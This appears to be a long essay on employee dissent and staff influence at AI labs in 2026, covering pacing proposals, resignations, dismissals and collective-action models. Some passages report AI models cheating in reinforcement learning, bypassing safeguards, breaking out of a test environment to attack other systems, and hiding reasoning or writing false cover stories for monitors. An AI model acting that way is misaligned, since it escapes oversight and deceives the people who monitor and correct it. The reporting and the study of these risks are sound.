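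On 30 November, the day he announced the delay, Amodei went beyond what the letter asked for. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and measures to pace the frontier. He wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed about the states but thought that even Anthropic's best practices were "woefully inadequate". He also objected that Anthropic speeds up the race by staying at the front to set an example.

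OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman presented Pachocki's idea of shared limits as a way to control how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, a lab could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The measure would be perplexity, which researchers can calculate directly from pre-training loss.

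To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a passage of N tokens and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The formula is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

The part inside the brackets is the pre-training loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so each shared limit would be a minimum perplexity.

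Perplexity is an attractive measure because it tends to fall smoothly as pre-training improves, whether through more chips or better methods. A limit on compute would miss the gains from better methods. Labs would still have to agree on a secret set of test texts and, because models divide text into tokens differently, on a common unit.

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, that it is easy to game, and that a limit would push labs to do more reinforcement learning. A lab could stop pre-training just short of the limit and use the saved compute to make the model better at coding, research or hacking, and those gains might not show up in its perplexity score.

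Moving the effort to reinforcement learning would be unfortunate, because both labs had traced part of the summer's trouble to it. Anthropic tested the connection by training one of its larger models on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat in. In simulations, the retrained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The model had not behaved nearly as badly before the extra training. Both versions had the same pre-training, and so the same pre-training loss.

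This does not rule out Pachocki's idea, since he proposed basing the limits only partly on loss, and the safeguards that a lab had to demonstrate could cover reinforcement learning too. But it means labs would need at least one more measure, probably of what models can do after all their training, and a way to stop one another from choosing tests that favour their own models. The signatories had asked the US government to organise that kind of work. By early December, the most detailed public discussion of it was between executives at two competing companies, and two of the main participants, Pachocki and Kaplan, had signed the letter.

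## Public dissent, resignations and dismissals in late 2026

Staff who signed the July letter had the support of some of their bosses. Over the next few months several employees of Anthropic and OpenAI criticised their own companies without that protection. Some resigned first and others kept their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers, though it denies that their opinions were the reason.

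### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years pre-training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. In early September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and he also decided to leave the industry, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as Nolan quotes him. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but he did not think any company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

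Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". "Whistleblower" is therefore slightly misleading, since he was making a prediction rather than reporting misconduct.

His finances made him easier to believe. He said Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any equity vests. He left two months short of that and kept none, while the company was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. This made it hard to accuse him of talking about extinction to make AI products sound powerful, as some people suspect AI companies do. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to hurt Anthropic, its rival, but he criticised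 OpenAI at least as harshly.

Two safety team leads at Anthropic supported him publicly and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also said that the company was "trying its best" and that the risk from current models was "low".

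Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, said he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger did not confirm the timeline in Coxon's post, which said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, little more than three years away. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. The figure is less unusual than it sounds. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

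Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, a lab's leaders already think AI is dangerous, so staff will not change the lab's course by convincing them of it. Staff would have to change what the leaders expect competitors to do, or make it harder for the lab to carry on.

### Leaving and staying

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Earlier resignations had also made the news. In February an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry, and others in the industry quit in protest or went public with their worries, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Nolan thinks Coxon's resignation stood out because it drew support from people who still worked at the company.

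It also led the television journalist Anderson Cooper to ask Amodei, Coxon's former boss, that month whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, which was almost Coxon's own wording. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei insisted in reply that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, and Coxon rejected this almost immediately. So8res is the username of Nate Soares, who had called the July letter too mild and is hardly neutral. Still, an employee would have found it much harder to contradict the chief executive so directly.

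In exchange, Coxon gave up any say in how Anthropic trains its models. There is no sign that his departure delayed a training run, and the company's stock-market listing went ahead that autumn. Amodei published his call for a slowdown in the same month, but he had already signed the July letter, so Coxon can at most have influenced when and how strongly Amodei made the case.

Hubinger and Marks kept their teams and their access to unreleased models, and could still argue with colleagues before a decision. They also had more to lose than Coxon by then, which makes their agreement with him stronger evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. But neither publicly set conditions for staying, so their statements informed outsiders without putting direct pressure on Anthropic, which could agree with much of what they said and continue as before.

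The two approaches worked better together than either would have alone. Coxon was probably the reason Hubinger and Marks chose that week to tell the public how worried they were, and their statements made it harder for Anthropic to treat Coxon as a junior researcher who had barely settled in.

### The belief that Anthropic must lead

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time but waited until 26 November to explain why. Zarkesh had joined in October 2024 to work on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and later led a team that ran infrastructure for researchers. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how a well-meant belief can make a company reluctant to slow down.

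The belief is that the world is better off if the people building the most powerful AI understand its risks, so anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. A safety measure that might make Anthropic fall behind then looks dangerous, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any such decision. By this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and finally came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself.

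Zarkesh also thinks the belief distorts how Anthropic sees its rivals. If the case for racing depends on OpenAI being less trustworthy, a more favorable view of OpenAI weakens it, which is uncomfortable for people who have built their identity around doing good. Coxon had made a similar complaint to Axios, saying there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. The two accounts support each other, although Zarkesh wrote later, after spending the intervening months talking to hundreds of people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

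Zarkesh cites two changes at Anthropic as evidence that safety policies gave way to competition. The company dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February, and it also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep business customers' data. Both changes fit the theory, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably have done the same, so they are better evidence of competitive pressure than of the moral reasoning that Zarkesh describes.

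The letter also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for sacrifices such as delaying its next pre-training run, so Anthropic does sometimes meet the letter's high standard. There are also real arguments for staying in front. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers the strategy "deeply flawed" but concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. However, CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead to spend on alignment research when it most needs one. If CA23 is right, this undermines the main reason for racing, which is to gain time for that research.

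The dispute over perplexity soon provided a partial test of the theory. Zarkesh called OpenAI's decision to publish its models' figures "a true olive branch", because labs guard this information closely and OpenAI could not be sure that others would follow. The letter predicted that Anthropic would struggle to trust its rivals or accept a rule that hurt its own position, and that there would be "perfectly reasonable arguments" against almost any rule.

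Eight days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures, the kind of response Zarkesh had feared might not come. But Kaplan also argued against relying on the measure. His objection about reinforcement learning is a good one, which Zarkesh had also made, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's competitive interests played any part. Zarkesh suspects Anthropic may have trouble telling too. The same doubt applies to OpenAI, which may prefer perplexity because it expects to do well under a limit based on it.

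Employees who want to slow a lab down may find this belief harder to overcome than greed, because their opponents inside the company also want AI to be safe and think that falling behind would make it less safe.

### OpenAI's change of position on regulation

Some staff wanted their employer to change its politics, a smaller concession than changing its training plans. Curi reported on 2 October that elite researchers were "challenging executives, shaping policy" and had become nearly as influential in the debate over AI safety as Altman or Amodei. Most of her examples came from OpenAI.

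Brockman had dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI had also shifted from resisting regulation and opposing candidates who supported it to working with lawmakers in several states. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers and other employees said they had helped bring about these changes. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

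OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed the "lot of debate" inside the company but said its policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and how quickly that technology was advancing. The two explanations overlap, because executives learn much of what they know about the technology from the researchers.

Curi cited sources close to the companies who said that executives were also responding to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and that once executives saw some regulation as inevitable, they preferred to shape it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that worries about electricity bills and jobs had made AI a central issue in the November midterm elections. A large gift to a pro-AI group would have attracted more criticism that autumn than a year earlier, regardless of what OpenAI's researchers thought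 of it. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the Hugging Face incident had also started a wider shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely.

Employees have an interest in claiming credit for the change, and OpenAI has an interest in denying that its staff set its policy. A source close to the Trump administration, who was not trying to flatter the researchers, said they had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, which is useful support for the employees' version. But officials who dislike a company's new position may blame the staff who argue for it most loudly. A White House official also called OpenAI "an incredible partner".

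The donation is better evidence of staff influence, because Brockman decided not to give a particular group more money after researchers had criticised it. He gave up little by agreeing with them, and the word "another" means that he had already donated. The bills are harder to judge, because a company that endorses a bill at the last minute may just be accepting a rule it expects to pass anyway.

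Staff probably affected both decisions, with the backlash and the incidents making it easier for executives to agree. Neither decision reallocated any compute or delayed a training run, although independent auditors could eventually make it harder for OpenAI to hide safety problems.

### The October dismissals

A day before Curi's article, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. The Wall Street Journal named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni worked on whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Both had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang had co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough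 to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular, according to the three in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who had received it.

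All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. The day after Balesni's post, and less than three weeks before his own employment at OpenAI ended, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

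The three gave their side on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in separate posts, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes in the most detail:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
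- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

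They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about how hard it was to monitor Astra. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access or ending its work with METR.

OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI also praised their willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

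OpenAI's position on METR is unclear. In its report on the company's first statement, The Straits Times listed work with an outside evaluator among the alleged violations. A week later, according to Forlini, OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

The public evidence doesn't show whether the dismissals were retaliation. They came soon after the three had criticised OpenAI in public, and the company has given no details that outsiders could check. But many other OpenAI employees had expressed similar fears and kept their jobs, including most or all of the 394 who, according to the letter, signed the July petition. An employer may also have good reasons not to publish the details of a confidentiality breach. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke rules that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people it found less troublesome. An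 investigator would need to know how the company had treated other employees who did the same things. OpenAI gave similar grounds when it dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, and that dispute was never clearly resolved.

No independent findings about the dismissals are known to have appeared by early December. Shortly before the dismissals, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but its scope is unclear.

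One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, they may have made staff more careful about what they tell these assessors. Korbak and colleagues complained that staff might now be fired for conduct they had considered normal a month earlier, and that nobody knew what was allowed.

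### The debate over releasing the strongest models

Employees were still talking to journalists in November, mostly anonymously. On the 24th, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

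The sources gave two technical reasons: more capable models get better at cheating in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safeguards, and the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Hiding or faking reasoning would weaken the monitoring method that Korbak and Balesni had been trying to preserve.

Two dozen sources, though many for a news story, do not show what share of staff agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of employees between them, some of the sources worked elsewhere, and people who are alarmed have more reason to call a reporter than people who are not. Hubinger, however, had written under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

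Mills described several options under discussion:

- The companies could keep future frontier models for their own use. Some people suggested that customers could still benefit through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.
- They could stop training new models altogether.
- They could carry on and try to fix the control problems, which some insiders thought possible.

The labs had already tried milder versions of the first option. In August Anthropic said it was using "Model 2" heavily for coding and other work but had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory models it never meant to sell. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead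 of IPOs* (2026) reported. Later in September OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, which was unreliable and often ignored instructions.

Keeping a model inside the company would stop criminals from buying access to it but would do little about accidents during testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

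Keeping models for internal use would also concentrate power. The few people who allocate compute inside a lab could use its best models to speed up research while customers, competitors and most officials had only weaker ones. Outsiders would take longer to find problems because they could not test the models. An employee who persuaded a lab to stop releasing models, but not to stop training them, might reduce misuse but make the race harder for outsiders to follow.

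Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These views are hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority. Marks may have been thinking mainly of senior researchers, or the executives may be worried but unwilling to give up the revenue.

Neither company is known to have adopted an internal-only policy or stopped training altogether since the article appeared. The clearest decision that autumn was Anthropic's delay of its next pre-training run, which does not settle whether the company will release the models it already has.

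## When staff pressure works and when it fails

Staff at AI companies have brought back a chief executive, made Google give up a contract and protected their own shares. No public case shows them getting more compute from unwilling managers. The table compares the main episodes. Its last column is the least certain, because staff were rarely the only people pressuring the company.

| Case | What did staff demand? | What would refusal have cost? | Which decision changed? | Did it last? | Likely without staff? |
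|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | An end to a Pentagon contract | Trouble keeping and hiring engineers | Google did not renew | For some years | No |
| Altman's removal, 2023 | His return and a new board | Possibly most of OpenAI's staff | Both happened | Yes | Less likely |
| Superalignment's compute, 2023–24 | The chips OpenAI had promised | Some resignations and bad publicity | None | – | – |
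| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | An end to threats against vested equity | The trust of everyone with equity | OpenAI dropped the terms | Apparently | Not so soon |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Continued nonprofit control (from former staff) | Little, but two attorneys general could block the plan | The nonprofit kept formal control | So far | Probably |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Limits on surveillance and autonomous killing | Discontent, while customers were also leaving | Tighter surveillance terms | Unknown | Quite possibly |
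| Google's classified work, 2026 | Refusal of all such work | No visible cost | None | – | – |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI down | Nothing, since employers agreed | Perhaps the length of some pauses | For weeks | Mostly |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Government action or a joint slowdown | Embarrassment | None known | – | – |
| OpenAI's politics, 2026 | Less money for a pro-AI group, more support for regulation | Discontent and a political backlash | A dropped donation and support for two bills | Too early to tell | The bills, perhaps |

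### What separates the successes from the failures

Most of the concessions required only one action. Google could let a contract lapse, and OpenAI could delete a clause from its exit papers. But the Superalignment team needed a favourable decision on compute every quarter, and a company can disappoint staff a little each time without provoking a revolt.

The number of colleagues who share the grievance also matters. OpenAI's exit agreement threatened everyone who held equity, whereas the compute shortage directly hurt one small team. The chips that team did not get went to other people in the company, so Leike was in effect asking his colleagues to give some up.

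Staff pressure worked best when someone more powerful wanted the same thing. Microsoft wanted Altman back, and the attorneys general could block OpenAI's restructuring. Such allies make success more likely but make it harder to tell how much the staff contributed.

Without such an ally, the petition against Google's classified deal failed. Workers at Google DeepMind's UK offices then asked for union recognition. According to The Next Web, 98% of the ballots cast in April favoured joining two unions, and the main issue was the Pentagon, not pay. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize" and that the request was at an early stage. The unions would represent around 1,000 people, but turnout cannot be inferred from the 98% figure. A recognised union could raise the same objection year after year, which a petition cannot do, but it would cover only the company's British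 staff, and Google signs its contracts in California.

Public cases may also understate what staff achieve. If an executive drops a plan because three important researchers dislike it, outsiders will probably never hear about it. They also won't hear about most private objections that fail, so the table is a poor guide to how often staff succeed.

### What a lab loses when researchers leave

Replaceability is how quickly and fully someone else would take over the work of a person who leaves. If researchers are easy to replace, threatening to resign gives them little influence, and resigning achieves little.

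Suppose 20 of a lab's 200 researchers leave, and the lab takes six months to hire replacements who are 80% as productive. If everyone contributed equally before, output falls by 10% for six months. The lab then has the equivalent of 180 + (20 × 0.8) = 196 of its original researchers, so output stays 2% below its old level. More generally, if *n* of *N* researchers leave and each replacement is *q* times as productive as the person replaced, the losses are

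$$\frac{n}{N}\ \text{before the replacements arrive, and}\quad \frac{n(1-q)}{N}\ \text{afterwards.}$$

Over the first year, this adds up to 6% of a year's output, or about three weeks of work. That is half the delay Anthropic chose for its next pre-training run in November. One researcher leaving would set the lab back about one day in the first year.

The result depends heavily on who leaves. If each of the 20 did as much as three of their colleagues, they produced a quarter of the lab's output. If the lab could then find only ordinary researchers to replace them, its output would stay about 17% lower. But if chips are scarcer than ideas, the remaining researchers can use the leavers' share of the chips for their own experiments, and output will fall by a smaller proportion than headcount.

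People who leave also take unwritten know-how with them, such as why a certain kind of training run tends to fail. If losing it slowed the remaining 180 researchers by 5% for six months, the initial drop in output would be 14.5% instead of 10%. Losing a whole team would probably do more damage than losing the same number of people from across the lab, because teammates can often fill in for one another.

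Now suppose the 20 join a rival that also had 200 researchers. The rival has 220 and their old employer 180, so the rival produces 22% more, and still 12% more after the replacements arrive. But the two labs together produce as much as before for the first six months and 4% more after that, because 20 new people have entered frontier research. If the 20 had left the industry, as Coxon did, the combined output would have been 5% lower for the first six months and 1% lower after that.

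Threatening to leave is an awkward tactic for staff who want to slow AI down. The departures a lab fears most are those of researchers who might join a competitor, but such moves may speed up the field as a whole. If the people leaving worked on safety, the lab may end up with less safety research and progress just as fast.

### Why some joint threats spread and others stall

One resignation does so little damage that staff leverage usually depends on people acting together. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple account of when they do. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the person starts to gain more than they lose by joining, so people with a lot to lose usually have high thresholds. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure, for example, to be slower to strike than teachers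 with it.

In his best-known example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the crowd is almost identical, but nobody is willing to be second and the riot ends with one rioter.

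Let *F*(*x*) be the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the proportion who have joined by time *t*. Then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The sudden jump does not depend on the neat sequence from 0 to 99. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When they were closely bunched, no more than about six people joined. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, nearly everyone did.

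Inferring what people want from how many of them act is therefore risky. In 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter to bring Altman back, and in February 2026 about 3% signed the one about military AI. They may well have cared more about Altman's removal, but not necessarily thirty times as much.

Real protests may be less fragile than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, presumably because someone who acts a little early can fill a gap. Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter describes a person with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 have joined, including 15 of the person's 20 friends. If friends count double, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Lab employees work in close teams, so a few respected colleagues can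 have more effect than many strangers.

Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone at OpenAI in 2023 lowered the thresholds by making it much safer to sign early. Without it, an early signatory risked losing a job, unvested equity and perhaps a visa if few others followed. Even a small reduction in thresholds can be decisive. In the crowd that stalled after one person, lowering every threshold by one makes all 100 join. At OpenAI, news reports also tracked the rising number of signatures, so employees who were still hesitating could see how many colleagues had signed.

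A strike over safety could not rely on an offer like Microsoft's. Microsoft was willing to hire OpenAI's researchers because they would go on building models. Another lab would want strikers for the same reason, and hiring them would defeat the purpose of the strike. Donors could pay the strikers instead. Half a year's pay for 200 people on the $5 million packages that Bahat mentions would come to $500 million, a fiftieth of what Nadella said it would have cost to hire OpenAI's whole team. A few very rich donors could afford that, but the money would not get a foreign researcher a visa or guarantee anyone a job afterwards.

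Existing organisations can partly make up for this, since their members already know one another. Groups including the Alphabet Workers Union and Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published their own open letter as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic arrived in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

Staff also speak out more readily than they leave. After Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks publicly supported him. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and meant to explain why at some point. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. There is no sign that Coxon's departure set off a wave of resignations.

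### A pledge to stop together

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposed a way for researchers to act without anyone having to go first. Each would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal was based on a moratorium in synthetic biology, where researchers voluntarily gave up work on "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

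The organisers would begin with a survey to find out which terms, if any, researchers would accept. They would then build a website where people signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The names would stay secret unless enough people signed. The public would see only a running count for each lab, with the labs' names hidden.

This design works well in Granovetter's model. Suppose the crowd that stalled at one person adopts a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures. Exactly 50 people have thresholds below 50. Each of them can sign safely, because the pledge has no effect unless 49 others also sign. Once these 50 have stopped work, the other 50 join one after another.

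Researchers would have to trust the website before signing. The organisers need to confirm that each signatory works at a lab without alerting the lab, and the proposal's author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address without risk. A leak would give employers a list of the people most willing to stop work. Safety and capabilities work overlap, so it would also be hard to check whether someone who comes to the office is keeping a promise to do only safety research.

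If the pledge took effect, a lab could dismiss the people who stopped work. US labour law protects strikes over pay and working conditions more clearly than strikes over what an employer makes. Many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens, and those on H-1B visas would have 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, probably less time than the stoppage would last. Researchers at Chinese labs could face consequences well beyond losing a job. Secrecy protects people while they are signing but does little for them afterwards. Large numbers would protect them best, because a lab can dismiss five people more easily than 500.

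Competition law is a bigger obstacle for companies than for their staff. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that US courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that defence when a society of engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public.

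Felstead applies this to *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would stop work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is low if each company decides on its own to pause, and high if they formally agree to stop together. It is somewhere in between if each company separately signs a contract with the same auditor. The commitments and checks that make a pause reliable are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement. A law that required the pause would largely solve the problem.

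Employees have more freedom to coordinate than companies do, because US competition law generally exempts workers who organise over their own employment. But the exemption may not cover a stoppage meant to limit what an industry produces. It would also be risky for executives to sign a pledge to stop work. Amodei and Pachocki could both sign a letter to the government, but if the leaders of rival labs promised to stop work together, a court might treat that as an agreement between the companies.

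The pledge as written will probably fail because it requires every lab to take part, so one lab with few willing signatories would prevent the stoppage everywhere. The proposed labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even the July letter, which asked nobody to stop work, attracted few signatures from Meta and had no noticeable support at xAI.

If researchers at the leading labs stopped work for a year, the reluctant labs left out of the stoppage would overtake them. A commenter on the proposal used the ECI, the capability index, to estimate that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leaders. A two-month stoppage would avoid this problem, but it would give governments little time to act.

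The survey and the running count might still be useful. Some researchers want joint action. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted by Axios, compared an explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." A count of people prepared to risk their jobs would be stronger evidence of such views than another letter. The author argues that even a failed pledge would help, because governments would see that they cannot rely on researchers to restrain the industry. That seems doubtful, because a low count could just as easily persuade governments that researchers are not very worried.

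### Staying or leaving

Without a joint plan, researchers who fear what their lab is building have to decide individually whether to stay. The best-known argument for staying is *Ten people on the inside*, an early 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Shlegeris imagines a lab that is rushing and does not take the danger seriously, but employs ten people who do. They have little influence and perhaps 3% of the company's compute. They can collect evidence of risk, do alignment research and add safety measures that need few resources and do not get in anyone's way, provided the company finds it easier to let them work than to fire them.

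Shlegeris thinks ten such people could substantially reduce the danger, and that ten is "much better than zero". Researchers elsewhere could help by developing methods that a tiny team can use. A commenter on the essay who often talks to people leaving the labs said they usually advise against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. They did not apply this advice to Anthropic, which already has many people who would try to put reasonable precautions in place. By this reasoning, a safety researcher is most useful at a lab with few others, where the work is also likely to be least pleasant.

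Other commenters thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One, who had worked at Google, said almost anything useful would disrupt other people's work, though monitoring a lab's internal use of its models after the fact might cause very little disruption. The same commenter thought 0.3% of compute was more realistic than 3%, but that ten people could still do something useful with that much.

The Superalignment team is a rough check on these numbers. It had about 25 people and reportedly got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, despite a famous leader and a public promise. At the same rate per person, ten people would get 0.4% to 0.8%, which is closer to the sceptic's figure, and Shlegeris's ten would have neither the famous leader nor the promise. Commenters also warned that the company might keep the team away from sensitive projects or stop hiring people like them. Whatever the real reason, OpenAI's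 dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang makes that worry more concrete.

But a small team's influence can grow quickly after an accident. Before the Hugging Face incident, few managers would have welcomed OpenAI's new rule that lets on-call staff interrupt a training run. Staff who had already designed such a system would have been useful after the incident.

The case for leaving can be just as simple. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an undated forum post, urges every reader at a lab to quit at once and supplies a resignation email. It promises that if they do, the disaster "will not happen". This is true only if nearly everyone quits, and the post offers no plan for getting them to.

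One commenter replied with the replaceability argument. They put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 50%, but thought that whoever replaced an employee who quit would probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. They thought it better to stay, and be ready for the day when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause. The author suggested a strike instead. The commenter expected that anyone who went on strike now would lose their job, but thought a strike might achieve something in a year or two. The author replied that this might be too late, and that firing well-known researchers would look terrible.

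The commenter is partly right, because if one departure sets a lab back by about a day, quitting quietly barely slows it down. But staying to build more capable models in the hope of a future revolt may fail too, since a revolt requires many people to recognise at the same time that they should act, and each may keep waiting for the others. Meanwhile, they advance the lab's work and acquire more equity, which gives them more to lose. Someone who plans to stay for this reason would have a stronger case if they had told trusted colleagues what would make them stop.

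People who leave can make their reasons public. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another thought that hardly anyone had quit purely in protest, and that those who did had not seen staying as a realistic option. If so, people have often lost their influence inside the company before they leave, so they have less of a choice between inside influence and outside criticism than it seems.

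Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they expect less conscientious people to take their place if they stop, but may take part in enormous harm if they continue. His own answer was to join METR, where he can examine the labs' systems without building them. METR's assessors can now work inside Anthropic, but they have no authority to stop a training run.

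## How long staff influence can last

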